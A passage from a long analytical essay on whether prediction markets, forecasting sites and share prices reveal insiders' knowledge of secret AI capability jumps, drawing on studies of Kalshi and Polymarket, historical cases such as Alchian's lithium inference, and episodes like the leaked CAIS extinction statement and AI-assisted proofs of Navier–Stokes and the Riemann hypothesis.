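The analysis so far assumes that the insider has decided to bet. Most people who know a secret won't, so the chance of a trade depends heavily on how many people know it. Suppose each insider has a 1% chance of trading, independently of the others. With 5 insiders, the chance that at least one trades is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With 30 it is 26%, and with 500 it is more than 99%. On average, five of the 500 would trade, which is enough to remove 83% of the uncertainty in Kyle's one-round model. A bet is therefore very likely on a release date that the marketing, legal and engineering departments all know, but probably not on a test result that five people have seen.

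The 99% chance that at least one of 500 insiders trades assumes that they decide independently, which they may not do. They work for one employer, read the same policy and hear about the same dismissals. Suppose there is an even chance that a recent firing has scared everyone off, and otherwise each insider trades with a probability of 2%. Each insider's average probability of trading is still 1%, but the chance that anyone trades falls from 99% to about 50%, because half the time nobody does. With five insiders, the chance hardly changes. Shared fear therefore matters most when many insiders know, which is when a market could otherwise rely on at least one of them trading. A missing contract has the same effect, since none of the 500 can bet on a question that no platform lists.

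A tip can also lead many people to make the same bet. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) describes a case from February 2026, when Kalshi offered a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and members of the fraternity bet that Bezos would stay away. The price of YES, the side that pays if the event happens, fell from about 70 cents to 30. An outsider counting accounts might have mistaken one source for dozens of independent ones. But the leak did move the price, and the stepson didn't have to bet himself.

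The 1% probably also varies with circle size. In a small circle, fear of being identified should push the figure below 1%, but having fewer rivals makes the bet more profitable, which pushes the figure up. For well-paid staff at an AI company, fear seems likely to have the larger effect.

### Whether insiders drive everyone else away

Sceptics worry that other traders will leave, as they do in theory in Glosten and Milgrom's closed market. Bartlett and O'Hara tested this on Kalshi. They took 41.6 million trades in about 478,000 markets from the exchange's records up to March 2026, and compared "single-name" markets, which are about one person or company, with "broad-based" markets on matters such as inflation and share indices. A contract on an AI company's next model would be single-name.

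Trades moved prices more in single-name markets than in broad-based ones, where insiders should be rarer. The moves also lasted, as they should if the traders were informed, though informed traders in this study include people who had done good research as well as insiders. But the gap between buying and selling prices was only modestly wider in single-name markets. Market makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in those markets, against 0.82 cents in the broad-based ones.

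Market makers made this money from other customers' optimism. Traders who accepted a quoted price in single-name markets bought YES about 60% of the time, but only about 31% of those trades were in markets where the event happened. Market makers mostly held their positions until the contract paid out, and they won on 63% of contracts. They lost more on each losing contract than they gained on each winning one, but still came out ahead. Even in the Bezos market, they made about $29,000 in total. They made $1.18 million in a similar market on the actor Mark Wahlberg, which had no reported leak.

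The most sophisticated firms were more cautious. Citadel Securities and two other large share-trading firms stayed out during the period, although Bartlett and O'Hara attribute this partly to the lack of any way to hedge a position. Susquehanna, which had experience of sports betting, entered alongside many small traders. Bartlett and O'Hara also cite a market on a Netflix earnings call as a warning that money from optimists can fail to cover losses to informed traders.

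An obscure AI contract might not draw the same optimistic crowd. The study covers only markets in which somebody traded, so it leaves out those that attracted no one. It could measure the gap between buying and selling prices for only about a third of single-name trades, mostly in the larger markets. The insiders in the Bezos market bet on NO, against the crowd, whereas someone who knew of a capability jump would usually buy YES along with the enthusiasts. The other YES orders would help hide the insider's trade, but the insider would pay an inflated price, and market makers used to hopeful buyers might infer little from the order.

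Polymarket's traders don't seem to have left either. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) reports $28.4 billion of trading by 2.4 million active accounts between January 2024 and March 2026. The law and finance researchers Mitts and Ofir estimate about $143 million in suspicious profits over a similar period, or about half a cent per dollar traded. Many bettors wouldn't notice a loss of that size, though it could be far larger in a small market where one insider was active.

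Such markets do attract insiders. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) collects eight publicly documented cases of suspected insider trading on Polymarket. The markets involved had volumes from $148,000 to $2.57 billion, and the cases didn't cluster in the busiest ones. Eight cases that happened to become public can't establish how common insider trading is, but they suggest that an insider could find an AI contract worth trading even if it had less volume than an election market.

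The price may still move very late. In Mancino and colleagues' sample of large markets, 68% of the volume was in contracts whose prices were close to the truth a week before the outcome, with an average error of 3 cents. But the contract on a US strike on Iran by 28 February 2026 stood at 17 cents a week before it paid out. Nechepurenko reports that six new accounts bet on the strike in the hours before it, paying as little as 10 cents per contract, and made about $1.2 million between them. Governments can decide such things late, so there may have been little for insiders to know a week earlier. Staff at an AI company can know about a finished model for months, so they have time to trade early. But a lone insider can also wait until a few days before the announcement, when the money comes back sooner and the plan is less likely to change.

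## What a bet on a secret capability can pay out on

An event contract pays out on what the public can check by the deadline. If a company has a far stronger model but stays silent about it, a bet that the model exists loses. An insider can wait to bet until the last few days before an announcement only if the company is going to make one.

Suppose an engineer is certain that the model exists and can pay 5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the company announces it by 31 December. The bet's value depends on the chance of an announcement by then. At 30%, the engineer makes 25 cents per contract on average. At 4%, the engineer loses a cent. Selling early, after a rumour has raised the price, doesn't remove this dependence, because the next buyer also needs an announcement to be paid. Even if every trader knew about the model, the price would settle near the chance of an announcement. A price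 of 30 cents could therefore mean that the company certainly has the model and has a 30% chance of announcing it. It could also mean that there is a 30% chance that the model exists, and that the company would announce it at once if it did.

### What real contracts require

Release contracts are the most common kind for AI models. On 26 March 2026 a leak exposed Anthropic's Mythos, and the company confirmed that it was testing the model with early users. The next day Polymarket opened *Claude Mythos released by…?*, a market on when the public would get the model. Its rules required a launch to the general public: "a closed beta or any form of private access will not suffice". In mid-May the market priced a release by 30 June at 11%, according to *Claude Mythos released by…?* (2026) on BetaPoly, a site that displays Polymarket's prices. Anthropic had published the model's test results five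 weeks earlier, so the capability jump was already public and the low price reflected only doubts about a public release.

Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Under the original rules, a model with a different name counted only if Anthropic or a consensus of credible reporting confirmed that it was the one in the leak. An insider who foresaw the launch could have lost the bet because of the name. A later market from Polymarket (2026) accepted any model that Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class". Kalshi's version, listed on the crypto wallet Solflare's page *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, required a model called Mythos, allowed a release limited to an expensive subscription, and barred anyone with material non-public information from trading.

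Leaderboard contracts pay on a published ranking. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors to choose between their answers. The contract in Accrue's *Which company has the top AI model end of January?* resolved to whichever company led the public leaderboard at noon, New York time, on 31 January 2026, with ties broken alphabetically. A model missing from the leaderboard couldn't win, however good it was. Polymarket's *Claude Mythos arena debut* didn't depend on whether the model was already available elsewhere, so in principle it could pay on a model that had no general release, as long as the model appeared on the public leaderboard.

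Test scores are closer to capability itself. In April 2026 Polymarket put a 12% chance on a Claude model scoring at least 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by 30 June, and a 3.6% chance on one scoring at least 55%. Thresholds like these could show how large a jump traders expect, but a score the company keeps secret can't settle any of these bets. Some contracts add further conditions. Polymarket's *Google Gemini Parlay* paid only if Gemini 3 reached 40% on that exam and 40% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and also met a leaderboard condition. An employee who had seen only one of the scores would still have had to guess whether the other conditions would be met.

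Some contracts depend on a prize committee's decision. The contract in Kalshi's *IMOAI* pays only if someone has won one of two prizes for AI systems that excel at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's announcement of a gold-medal-level result in 2025 would not have triggered a payout by itself.

The longest wait comes with the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven famous mathematics problems. The Kalshi rules in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* require an official award announcement from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prizes. Neither a peer-reviewed proof nor a counterexample counts without the institute's verification. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires publication in a qualifying outlet, then at least two years of scrutiny, and general acceptance among mathematicians. An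 expert committee then reports to the institute, which has sole discretion and doesn't have to explain its decision.

The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, on 20 November 2026. Two weeks later, the Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed the news in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) but gave no award and defended its "unhurried" process. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day it was announced, the rules would not allow an award before late November 2028. In June 2026 the contract on an award before 2030 cost 38 cents. An insider who bought it with a correct proof in hand would have needed a journal to publish the proof by the end of 2027 and the institute to make the award by the end of 2029. The contract on an award before 2028 cost 13 cents. Unless the institute changed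 its rules, that contract could pay out only for a solution already published by the end of 2025.

Polymarket's *Will a Millennium Prize Problem be solved before the end of 2025* had looser wording and also paid if the institute announced that a problem had been solved. That contract expired almost eleven months before the Riemann proof. If one with the same wording had been open in December 2026, traders could have argued over whether the institute's statement counted as such an announcement, because the institute welcomed the news that a proof had been "found and formally verified" but described human understanding of it as still to come.

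On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the question *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* counted work by OpenAI's private models, provided that the proof became public before 2027 and before anyone else's. An OpenAI employee who bet YES because they knew of a finished but unpublished proof would have lost on 20 November, because Alpöge had worked with Anthropic's Claude. One commenter put the chance of a YES that year below 1 in 100,000 but still thought betting against it wasn't worth tying up play money.

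A contract that paid on a computer-checked proof would have avoided most of this delay. Volunteers who maintain the proof-checking software Lean confirmed the Riemann proof within five days. An early buyer might also have got a good price. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035, according to a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

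Contracts on incidents or official findings could cover models that a company never releases. But an incident contract pays only if someone reports the incident, and a well-contained model may never cause one. A regulator can examine an internal model, but the contract may expire before it finishes, and it may keep its findings confidential.

A sponsor could reduce the problem by betting on what was true on one date and accepting evidence until a later one. For example, the bet could be on whether Anthropic was using an internal model stronger than Mythos 5 on 15 July 2026, with evidence accepted until the end of 2027. Anthropic's disclosure of Model 2 in August would probably have settled it. An insider could buy such a contract without guessing the month of disclosure, but still wouldn't win if the company kept quiet until the end of 2027.

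Another option is to refund everyone if no good evidence appears. Insiders then lose only time when the company stays silent, but the price can't be read directly as the chance of a jump. Suppose that chance is 10%, and that the company would confirm a jump in half the cases where one happened but prove there was no jump in only 2% of the cases where none did. The fair price is then 74 cents, because bets are refunded in most of the cases where there was no jump.

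### Why silence lowers the price

Most of these are deadline contracts, which pay if something happens by a given date. Documented insider trading on Polymarket also tends to involve them, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026). Their prices fall when nothing happens, and the fall is easy to mistake for news.

Suppose outsiders believe that a company has a 10% chance of announcing a major jump in any given month. The chance of twelve months without an announcement is 0.9¹², or 28%, so a one-year contract that pays $1 if the company announces a jump starts at 72 cents. If no announcement comes, the price is 47 cents after six months, 27 after nine and 10 after eleven. The price falls because less time is left, even though nobody has learned anything about the company's models. If traders were also unsure about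 the 10%, they would lower it as the silence continued, and the price would fall faster.

With a constant rate λ and time τ remaining, the price is

p = 1 − e^(−λτ)

Nechepurenko uses this form to measure leaks, with a different λ for each category of event. He estimates λ only from markets in which the event happened, which may overstate how quickly events happen.

A price that stays at 72 cents for six months without an announcement is therefore 25 cents higher than expected, and might reflect informed buying. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) corrects for this by measuring price moves against the expected decline. If the announcement came after nine months with the price at 27 cents, a simple comparison would suggest that traders had moved away from the truth, but the corrected measure would show no unusual movement.

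Nechepurenko's leakage score is zero by definition if the deadline passes without the event. It would therefore not count anyone who correctly bet on a jump that the company kept hidden, so it can't show how often such bets happen.

A single price also mixes whether something will happen with when it will happen. In April 2026, Polymarket's traders put the chance that Anthropic would provide Mythos to the US government at 7% by the end of that month and 75% by the end of June. The first price alone would have made the handover look unlikely, though traders mostly thought it was a few weeks off.

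Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, separate whether an event happens from when it happens by analyzing the prices for all of a question's deadlines together, as a "deadline ladder". The price for the latest deadline gives the chance that the event happens within the period. Dividing an earlier deadline's price by that price gives the chance that the event happens by the earlier date, if it happens within the period. For Mythos and the government, that is 7/75, or about 9%.

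They applied the method to Polymarket's contracts on conflicts and diplomacy. Only about an eighth of the information in those prices concerned timing, and the uncertainty was wide enough that the true share could be zero. They also dated 208 unscheduled events that happened. Among the events with contracts trading one day before the first public report, 56% had their most heavily traded contract at 50 cents or more, compared with all 51 central-bank decisions in a comparison group. The median price for military strikes and ceasefires was 32 cents. Where a ladder implied a date, that date was usually too late, by a median of 18 days.

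Reading the whole ladder helped somewhat. When it gave at least a 50% chance of an event within seven days, the event followed 45% of the time, against 24% for a single contract. But the ladder flagged only 19% of the events, compared with 44% for the single contract.

The study covers geopolitics on one platform, so its numbers may not apply to AI. Still, a surprise model launch resembles a military strike more than a central-bank meeting, because a few people choose the date in private and can change it. A ladder can reveal only whether and when the company will announce a jump, so its prices would be the same whether the company has no jump or has one it will never admit to.

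### Bets that nobody can collect

The worst outcomes of a capability jump are poor subjects for a bet. If AI kills everyone, nobody can collect, so even someone certain of the danger gains nothing by buying YES. The price can therefore stay near zero however high the risk.

The other side has little reason to trade either. Suppose a contract on human extinction runs for 14 years and YES costs 5 cents. NO costs 95 cents and pays $1 at the end, a return of under 0.4% a year. A trader who could earn 4% elsewhere would pay no more than 58 cents for NO, even if they thought the risk was zero. So unless the platform pays interest, that trader would have no reason to bet against YES at any price up to 42 cents.

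Smaller catastrophes leave people alive to collect, but their winnings may buy less or matter less to them. A trader who sees a 10% chance of disaster, and thinks a dollar afterwards would be worth 20 cents to them, would pay only about 2 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the disaster happens. Based on the odds alone, the contract would be worth 10 cents. An insider who believes a secret model is dangerous might do better to bet on a minor incident that leaves markets and courts working, but then the problem is again who would report it.

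### Stock prices that reflected secrets

A bet on shares can pay out without anyone ruling on what happened. A trader who buys before good news can sell at a profit once other investors value the company more highly, even if nobody ever confirms the reason. Three studies suggest, with varying strength, that share prices can reflect secrets in this way.

In the best-known case, the economist Armen Alchian wanted to know which metal the hydrogen bomb used. He worked at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US military, but his colleague Herman Kahn refused to tell him. Alchian listed the candidate metals, looked up the companies that produced them and asked a broker for their share prices. Only the shares of Lithium Corporation of America had risen sharply. He circulated a paper naming lithium, and RAND suppressed and destroyed it.

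Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the study from old newspapers. He compared Lithium Corporation's share price around the test of a lithium-fuelled bomb on 1 March 1954 with the share prices of beryllium, thallium and thorium producers and with the Dow Jones index. Lithium Corporation's shares rose 73% in two months, from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 on the last trading day before the test. They gained another 28% in March, when the index rose 2.3%, and ended the year up 461%.

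Alchian was right about lithium, but the case is weaker evidence than it seems. *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that hydrogen bombs might contain lithium. The shares did not react on the day of the test, and they rose fastest after the *New York Times* reported a huge hydrogen blast two weeks later. Alchian remembered a rise to about $13 by December 1953, but the shares didn't reach that price until the following March. *Explosive returns* (Struby 2024) confirmed the result with more rigorous tests, though the result depends somewhat on which period is treated as normal. People also retell this case because the guess was right, and nobody has counted the similar guesses that failed.

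The timing is more precise for the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. An official commission took more than four months to blame seals in the booster rockets made by Morton Thiokol. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) compared that company's shares with those of the three other main shuttle contractors, minute by minute. So many people wanted to sell Morton Thiokol shares that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in them within 13 minutes of the explosion. They closed down 12%, while the other contractors' shares lost 2% to 3%.

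Morton Thiokol also depended more on the shuttle. In the comments on the blog post *Crowds and market caps* (2005), James Surowiecki accepted that this might explain part of the gap. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that it would explain a fall of about 4.5%, because Morton Thiokol got 18% of its sales from NASA and the other companies got 9% to 12%. The $200 million drop in its market value roughly matched what the disaster later cost it.

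They couldn't find out who had brought the information to the market. Some Morton Thiokol engineers had warned against launching in the cold, but company insiders reported no sales that day. If everyone who sold before the halt knew the cause, together they avoided losses of only about $114,000. Traders may simply have guessed correctly after seeing the explosion. With a hidden AI model, traders would have no such public event to prompt a guess.

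The coup study is the most useful of the three for secret capabilities, because prices moved on decisions the public knew nothing about. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) studied five countries whose governments had seized foreign companies' property and then become targets of CIA-backed coup plots: Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. They used declassified files to date 22 secret decisions that made a coup more or less likely. For each decision, they measured how the affected companies' shares performed over the next four days, after adjusting for the wider market.

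A company that had lost all its assets to the government could expect its shares to rise 9.4% in the four days after a secret coup authorisation, and more than 13% after sixteen days. Shares also rose 13.4% in the four days after decisions about coups that the planners later cancelled, so investors could gain even when no coup took place. The effect disappeared when the researchers shifted the dates by 5 to 40 days in either direction. They found no effect for Cuba, perhaps because newspapers had already reported the plans or because traders expected the invasion to fail.

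But an outsider at the time would have struggled to see any of this. The average company had only about 18% of its value at stake, so its shares gained about 1.6% over the four days. If its shares were as volatile as Morton Thiokol's before the disaster, a typical four-day move would have been nearly 4%. The researchers found the pattern by averaging many events, using secret dates from files the government released years later.

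### Shares, private stakes and bonds in AI

Lithium Corporation's share price was a useful signal because the company did little besides produce lithium. Newhard left out DuPont and Monsanto because they were too large and varied for one metal to affect their share prices much. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has the same problem. If a company is worth $4 trillion, a secret model that adds $80 billion to its value raises the share price by only 2%, and a good quarter for advertising could raise it by the same amount.

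A stake in a company devoted to AI would be a better match. But while such a company is private, its shares rarely trade, often can't be sold without its consent, and may have no public price. A funding round sets a price, and investors may learn about internal models before they agree to it. A sharp rise in valuation could therefore be a clue to a secret jump, but it could also reflect sales growth or general enthusiasm, and the company decides when the round happens.

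An insider could instead trade shares in suppliers or rivals, but could be right about the model and still choose the wrong trade. A stronger model might raise demand for chips, or lower it if the advance made models cheaper to run. A trader who knew about Mythos might have sold shares in cybersecurity firms because it could defeat their products, or bought them because frightened customers would spend more on defence. Alchian had an easier task, since a bomb that used lithium was plainly good for a company that sold lithium.

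Government bond yields reflect broader expectations. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save, and borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. Fear of extinction also gives people less reason to save, which raises rates too. Fear of losing their jobs makes people save more, which lowers rates. A change in yields could show that investors expect something large, but not whether it is good or which company is responsible. One engineer's savings are also far too small to move the market.

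Insiders' orders are hard to notice in a large market, but a small trader's order is also unlikely to move the price enough to reveal what the trader knows. That would probably take a much richer trader or a rumour that reached many people.

Price reactions to public model launches show only how investors respond to public news, not whether markets detect secret capabilities. A closer test would copy the coup study and start from the dates when staff first saw a strong model, some of which companies now publish. Anthropic staff first got Mythos on 24 February 2026, and the leak came on 26 March, so researchers could look for unusual moves in the shares of rivals, partners and security firms during that month. One month is far too little to distinguish trading on secret information from chance, and a convincing study would need perhaps as many dates as the 22 in the coup files.

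## Which AI secrets showed up in bets and forecasts before they were announced

Outsiders can now date several AI secrets almost as precisely as researchers dated the coup decisions. For some of these secrets, records of bets or forecasts from the preceding days still exist. Most of the suspicious bets were on the timing of events such as product launches. Forecasts of what AI could do show little sign of inside knowledge, but insiders seldom had a suitable contract to bet on.

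### Product launches and Altman's return

OpenAI launched a web browser built around ChatGPT in October 2025. In the 40 hours before the launch, 13 wallets (accounts with public trades but anonymous owners) with no trading history appeared on Polymarket and bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Wired published these figures from the financial data firm Unusual Whales, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of Wired's report.

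The average stake was nearly $24,000, which is a lot for a first bet. But one person may have controlled several of the wallets, or one tip may have reached several friends, as in the Bezos market. How much the bets revealed also depends on the price paid per contract, which Unusual Whales' figures don't include. At an average of 50 cents, the bettors would have made about $309,000. At 90 cents, they would have made about $34,000, and other traders would already have thought the launch almost certain. Either way, an outsider who spotted the wallets immediately would have had less than two days' warning of a product that people were already betting on.

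Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider bets on OpenAI since March 2023. Its criteria included account age, trading history and stake size. The bets concerned the release dates of products such as Sora, GPT-5 and OpenAI's browser, and whether Altman would keep his job. At least 43 of the wallets had only one flagged position, which is consistent with people who knew one secret but also with casual bettors who got lucky once.

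Two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. They made more than $16,000 and never used the wallet to bet again. Only Altman, the board and the people negotiating between them could have known much about his chances, and even they may not have known the outcome that early.

The bets on GPT-5.2 came somewhat further ahead of the launch than those on the browser. Over about a week, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. Someone who followed press rumours about OpenAI closely could have placed the same bets. OpenAI has not said which bets the employee it fired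 made. The Information and Wired both published after the launches, so their readers got no advance warning.

### How the extinction statement leaked

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it. People who had seen the statement early had already been betting on its release for over a week on Manifold, which uses play money called mana (then about 100 to the dollar).

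A Manifold user called Quinesweeper, who knew that a statement was being prepared, opened three markets on 20 May. Traders could bet on whether another well-recognised letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. The May market opened at 50%, like every new Manifold market, and traders with no reason to expect a statement so soon quickly lowered the probability to 10%.

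On the first day, the only person who bought YES in the May market was Firstuserhere, a familiar Manifold user who worked on AI. He had reason to suspect that a letter was coming but didn't know when. The market had so little money in it that his bets of about 300 mana, or $3, made the price spike. Each time, other traders pushed it back down.

Quinesweeper bought YES in his own market the next day. A few commenters suspected inside knowledge. Others worried that, because this was his first market, he might declare the answer to be YES whatever happened and keep the winnings. Manifold's staff promised to correct any false resolution so that people could bet on what they actually believed.

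CAIS then privately asked Quinesweeper to delete the market. He sold his YES position and the price dipped, so an insider trying to protect the secret had moved the price away from the truth. On 23 May he asked Manifold to delete the markets, without saying the request concerned CAIS, and the staff replied that they had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. He made the market harder to find, hid some of the comments and changed his username, which had been his real name. Other users found this strange and began sharing links to the market, which drew even more attention to it.

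Also on 23 May, a user called Hyperion, who had seen the letter, the list of signatories and the release date, told two other users about the letter. All three bet heavily on YES. Firstuserhere recognised former colleagues among the buyers and learned the release date by asking them. He had earlier told other traders, truthfully, that he had no inside information. After learning the date, he stopped commenting and kept buying while they still believed him.

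A few of the insiders knew one another and agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying cheaply without giving themselves away. The agreement let them avoid the race to trade in Holden and Subrahmanyam's model and act more like the patient lone insider in Kyle's.

Jokes also helped hide the insiders. Hyperion's group kept pasting the same block of text into the comments, other users joined in, and the insiders began posting memes. They may have wanted to attract more bets against them or to protect CAIS. Some traders became convinced that there was no statement and that people were buying YES for fun. Meanwhile, a user called Mira placed buy orders on both sides to profit from the swings, and the price settled around 50%.

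Manifold's top trader, known as Jack, worked out most of this and still lost overall. He was 95% sure that somebody in the market had inside information. He also noticed that Firstuserhere would pay up to 90% for YES in the June and July markets but only 30% to 40% in the May market, until the last couple of days, when Firstuserhere went up to 70%. Jack concluded that the insiders expected a statement but weren't sure of the date. On 29 May, the day before publication, he put the chance of a statement by the end of May at 55%. He bet on NO for May and on YES for June and July, and his winnings on the later dates covered only part of his loss on May.

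The bet was sensible given his estimate. With YES at 70 cents, NO would have cost 30 cents, and Jack thought it was worth 45. He sized his bets with the Kelly criterion, which gives the stake that makes a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run. Here that stake would be (0.45 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 21% of the available money, on NO. Jack said afterwards that he should probably have raised his estimate further. It was also much easier for him to buy large amounts of NO than of YES, as one would expect when insiders are taking the other side.

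Mira did better by privately confronting Firstuserhere, and then stopped trading both sides and bet more than 150,000 mana ($1,500) on YES.

The last big move came from Katja Grace, an AI researcher who had signed the statement and had heard what time it would come out. She stayed up refreshing the page and bet only once the statement was public. Her bet moved the price from 59% to 92%. CAIS announced the statement on Twitter 24 minutes later.

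The price rose from 10% to 59% in ten days, before the statement was public, which multiplied the odds by about 13. Several outsiders worked out that a statement was coming, and they had more warning than anyone got from the bets on OpenAI's launches. But the day before, the price for the right month was still not far from 50%. The insiders risked very little money, and CAIS had no obvious way to punish most of them. Google had also accidentally indexed the statement, so a determined searcher could have found it.

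### Mythos and the October proofs

Before the leak of 26 March 2026, outsiders didn't know Mythos's name and couldn't have written a contract on it. A contract anticipating OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 would have been even harder to write. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), by the mathematician Olle Häggström, recounts that the company announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem in mathematics. The closest comparison is Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, which used a list of conjectures from Wikipedia. In April 2026 its 24 traders put the chance that AI would solve at least one at 29% before 2027 and 42% before 2028. An April price can't reveal whether anyone at OpenAI was betting in September, and the market wouldn't have distinguished one solution from several hundred.

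### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related questions for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which draws on Buckmaster's account, reports that they had a breakthrough on 15 August 2026, solving a version of the problem for the Euler equations. These equations leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid.

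By 1 September OpenAI had heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. It had been training a new model since 28 August, and the model's results on internal tests, including in mathematics, were already the best the company had seen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the rumour and the model's progress prompted the company to try the model on every open Millennium problem. Nearly 100 agents first solved a different version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler result to build on. About 10,000 agents solved Navier–Stokes on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. Checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours. OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed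 by credit controversy* (2026).

OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September and described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its best public model. The breakthrough on the Euler equations had not been public for 24 days. The new model's existence was secret for only 11 days after training began, and the Navier–Stokes proof was secret for three. A monthly survey or a slow-moving market could have missed both of OpenAI's secrets.

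Forecasters had not expected anything like this so soon. In November 2025, 61 people on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people don't bet money, gave a median date of September 2031 for the next solution to a Millennium problem. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, less than three months before OpenAI's agents found their proof, its median was December 2035. It had only 17 forecasters, though, so a few inattentive ones could have shifted the median a lot.

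Kalshi's contract on the next Millennium Prize had moved sharply earlier in the year, but at the wrong time. According to Octagon AI's automated summary of its price history, the contract opened at 20%, drifted down and then jumped to 40% in early February 2026. By April it was back at 15%. If somebody bought in February because they knew of a secret solution, that solution did not become public in the following months. A rumour, a mistaken bettor or one large order in a quiet market could also explain the jump.

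It is unknown whether the contract moved again in August or September, because Octagon AI's price history ends in April and Solflare's prices are from June, when they implied a 3% chance of an award before 2027. Someone who knew of OpenAI's proof would have had little reason to push that price up, because the prize has a two-year wait. Kalshi's rules also exclude disproofs unless a contract specifically allows them, and OpenAI had proved that smooth flow can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts such an answer, but a trader could not have been sure that Kalshi would. OpenAI also said it did not intend to claim the prize.

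A Manifold contract named the wrong company. *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* had 17 traders and stood at 22% in December 2025. Newspapers had reported that the DeepMind team was close, so traders had a public reason to expect progress. But an OpenAI employee who knew of the September proof would have had no reason to buy YES, and might have bought NO because a rival's solution had become less newsworthy.

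Gossip spread faster than any known price moved. The rumour reached OpenAI within 17 days and was circulating online among mathematicians before the announcement, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. In *Navier-Stokes in the news*, the blogger and mathematician John D. Cook passed on a version in which someone had solved one Millennium problem.

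Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved one related problem, not the two Millennium problems OpenAI had heard about, and they had done so partly with a model that OpenAI sold to the public. Anyone who took the rumour as evidence of a secret and much stronger model would have been right that one existed, but largely by luck, and wrong about which company had it. OpenAI had one, and the rumour was part of the reason it spent millions of dollars testing the model.

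### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof made with an unreleased version of Claude. Forecasters still expected a proof to take years. Metaculus' central estimate was 2035 only days earlier, according to Häggström, and a month before that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

The Metaculus estimate had been moving in the right direction, and Mowshowitz notes that it was in the 2040s as recently as July. In November 2025, a separate Metaculus question with 21 forecasters had put the solution at December 2059. Public news alone could have led forecasters to bring their dates forward. In August, Anthropic published a result that Claude had found after the company asked it to tackle the Riemann hypothesis itself. The Navier–Stokes proof followed in September, and OpenAI's October manuscripts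 included one on a weaker version of the hypothesis.

If the chance were the same every year, a median of mid-2035 would mean about an 8% chance per year, or 0.15% per week. Mowshowitz cautions that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts current, so an up-to-date estimate would have been somewhat earlier, though he doesn't think it would have been close to 2026.

Metaculus is also poorly suited to revealing a secret that only one person knows. Its central estimate is roughly a median, so with 21 forecasters it is the eleventh-earliest date. If a forecaster who had said 2060 learned of the proof and changed their answer to this month, the median would move only to what had been the tenth-earliest date. In a market, the same person could bet more money and move the price further.

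The finished proof also had little time to leak. Alpöge's timeline, as Mowshowitz summarises it, starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, when Alpöge and Claude proved a more general form of the hypothesis, four days before the proof was announced. A forecast made a week before that announcement could have reflected confidence in the model or in an unfinished argument, but not knowledge of the completed general proof. Alpöge wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end, so even he may not have known long beforehand that they would succeed.

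On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). After September, any forecaster could have guessed that they were still working on the problem, but a contract on the first solution would no longer have been useful.

Play-money traders had several contracts on Riemann, but none gave an insider at Anthropic a good opportunity:

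- The busiest was Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, with 178 traders. It counted private models, but it stood at 1% in December 2025 and closed at the end of that month, almost eleven months too early.
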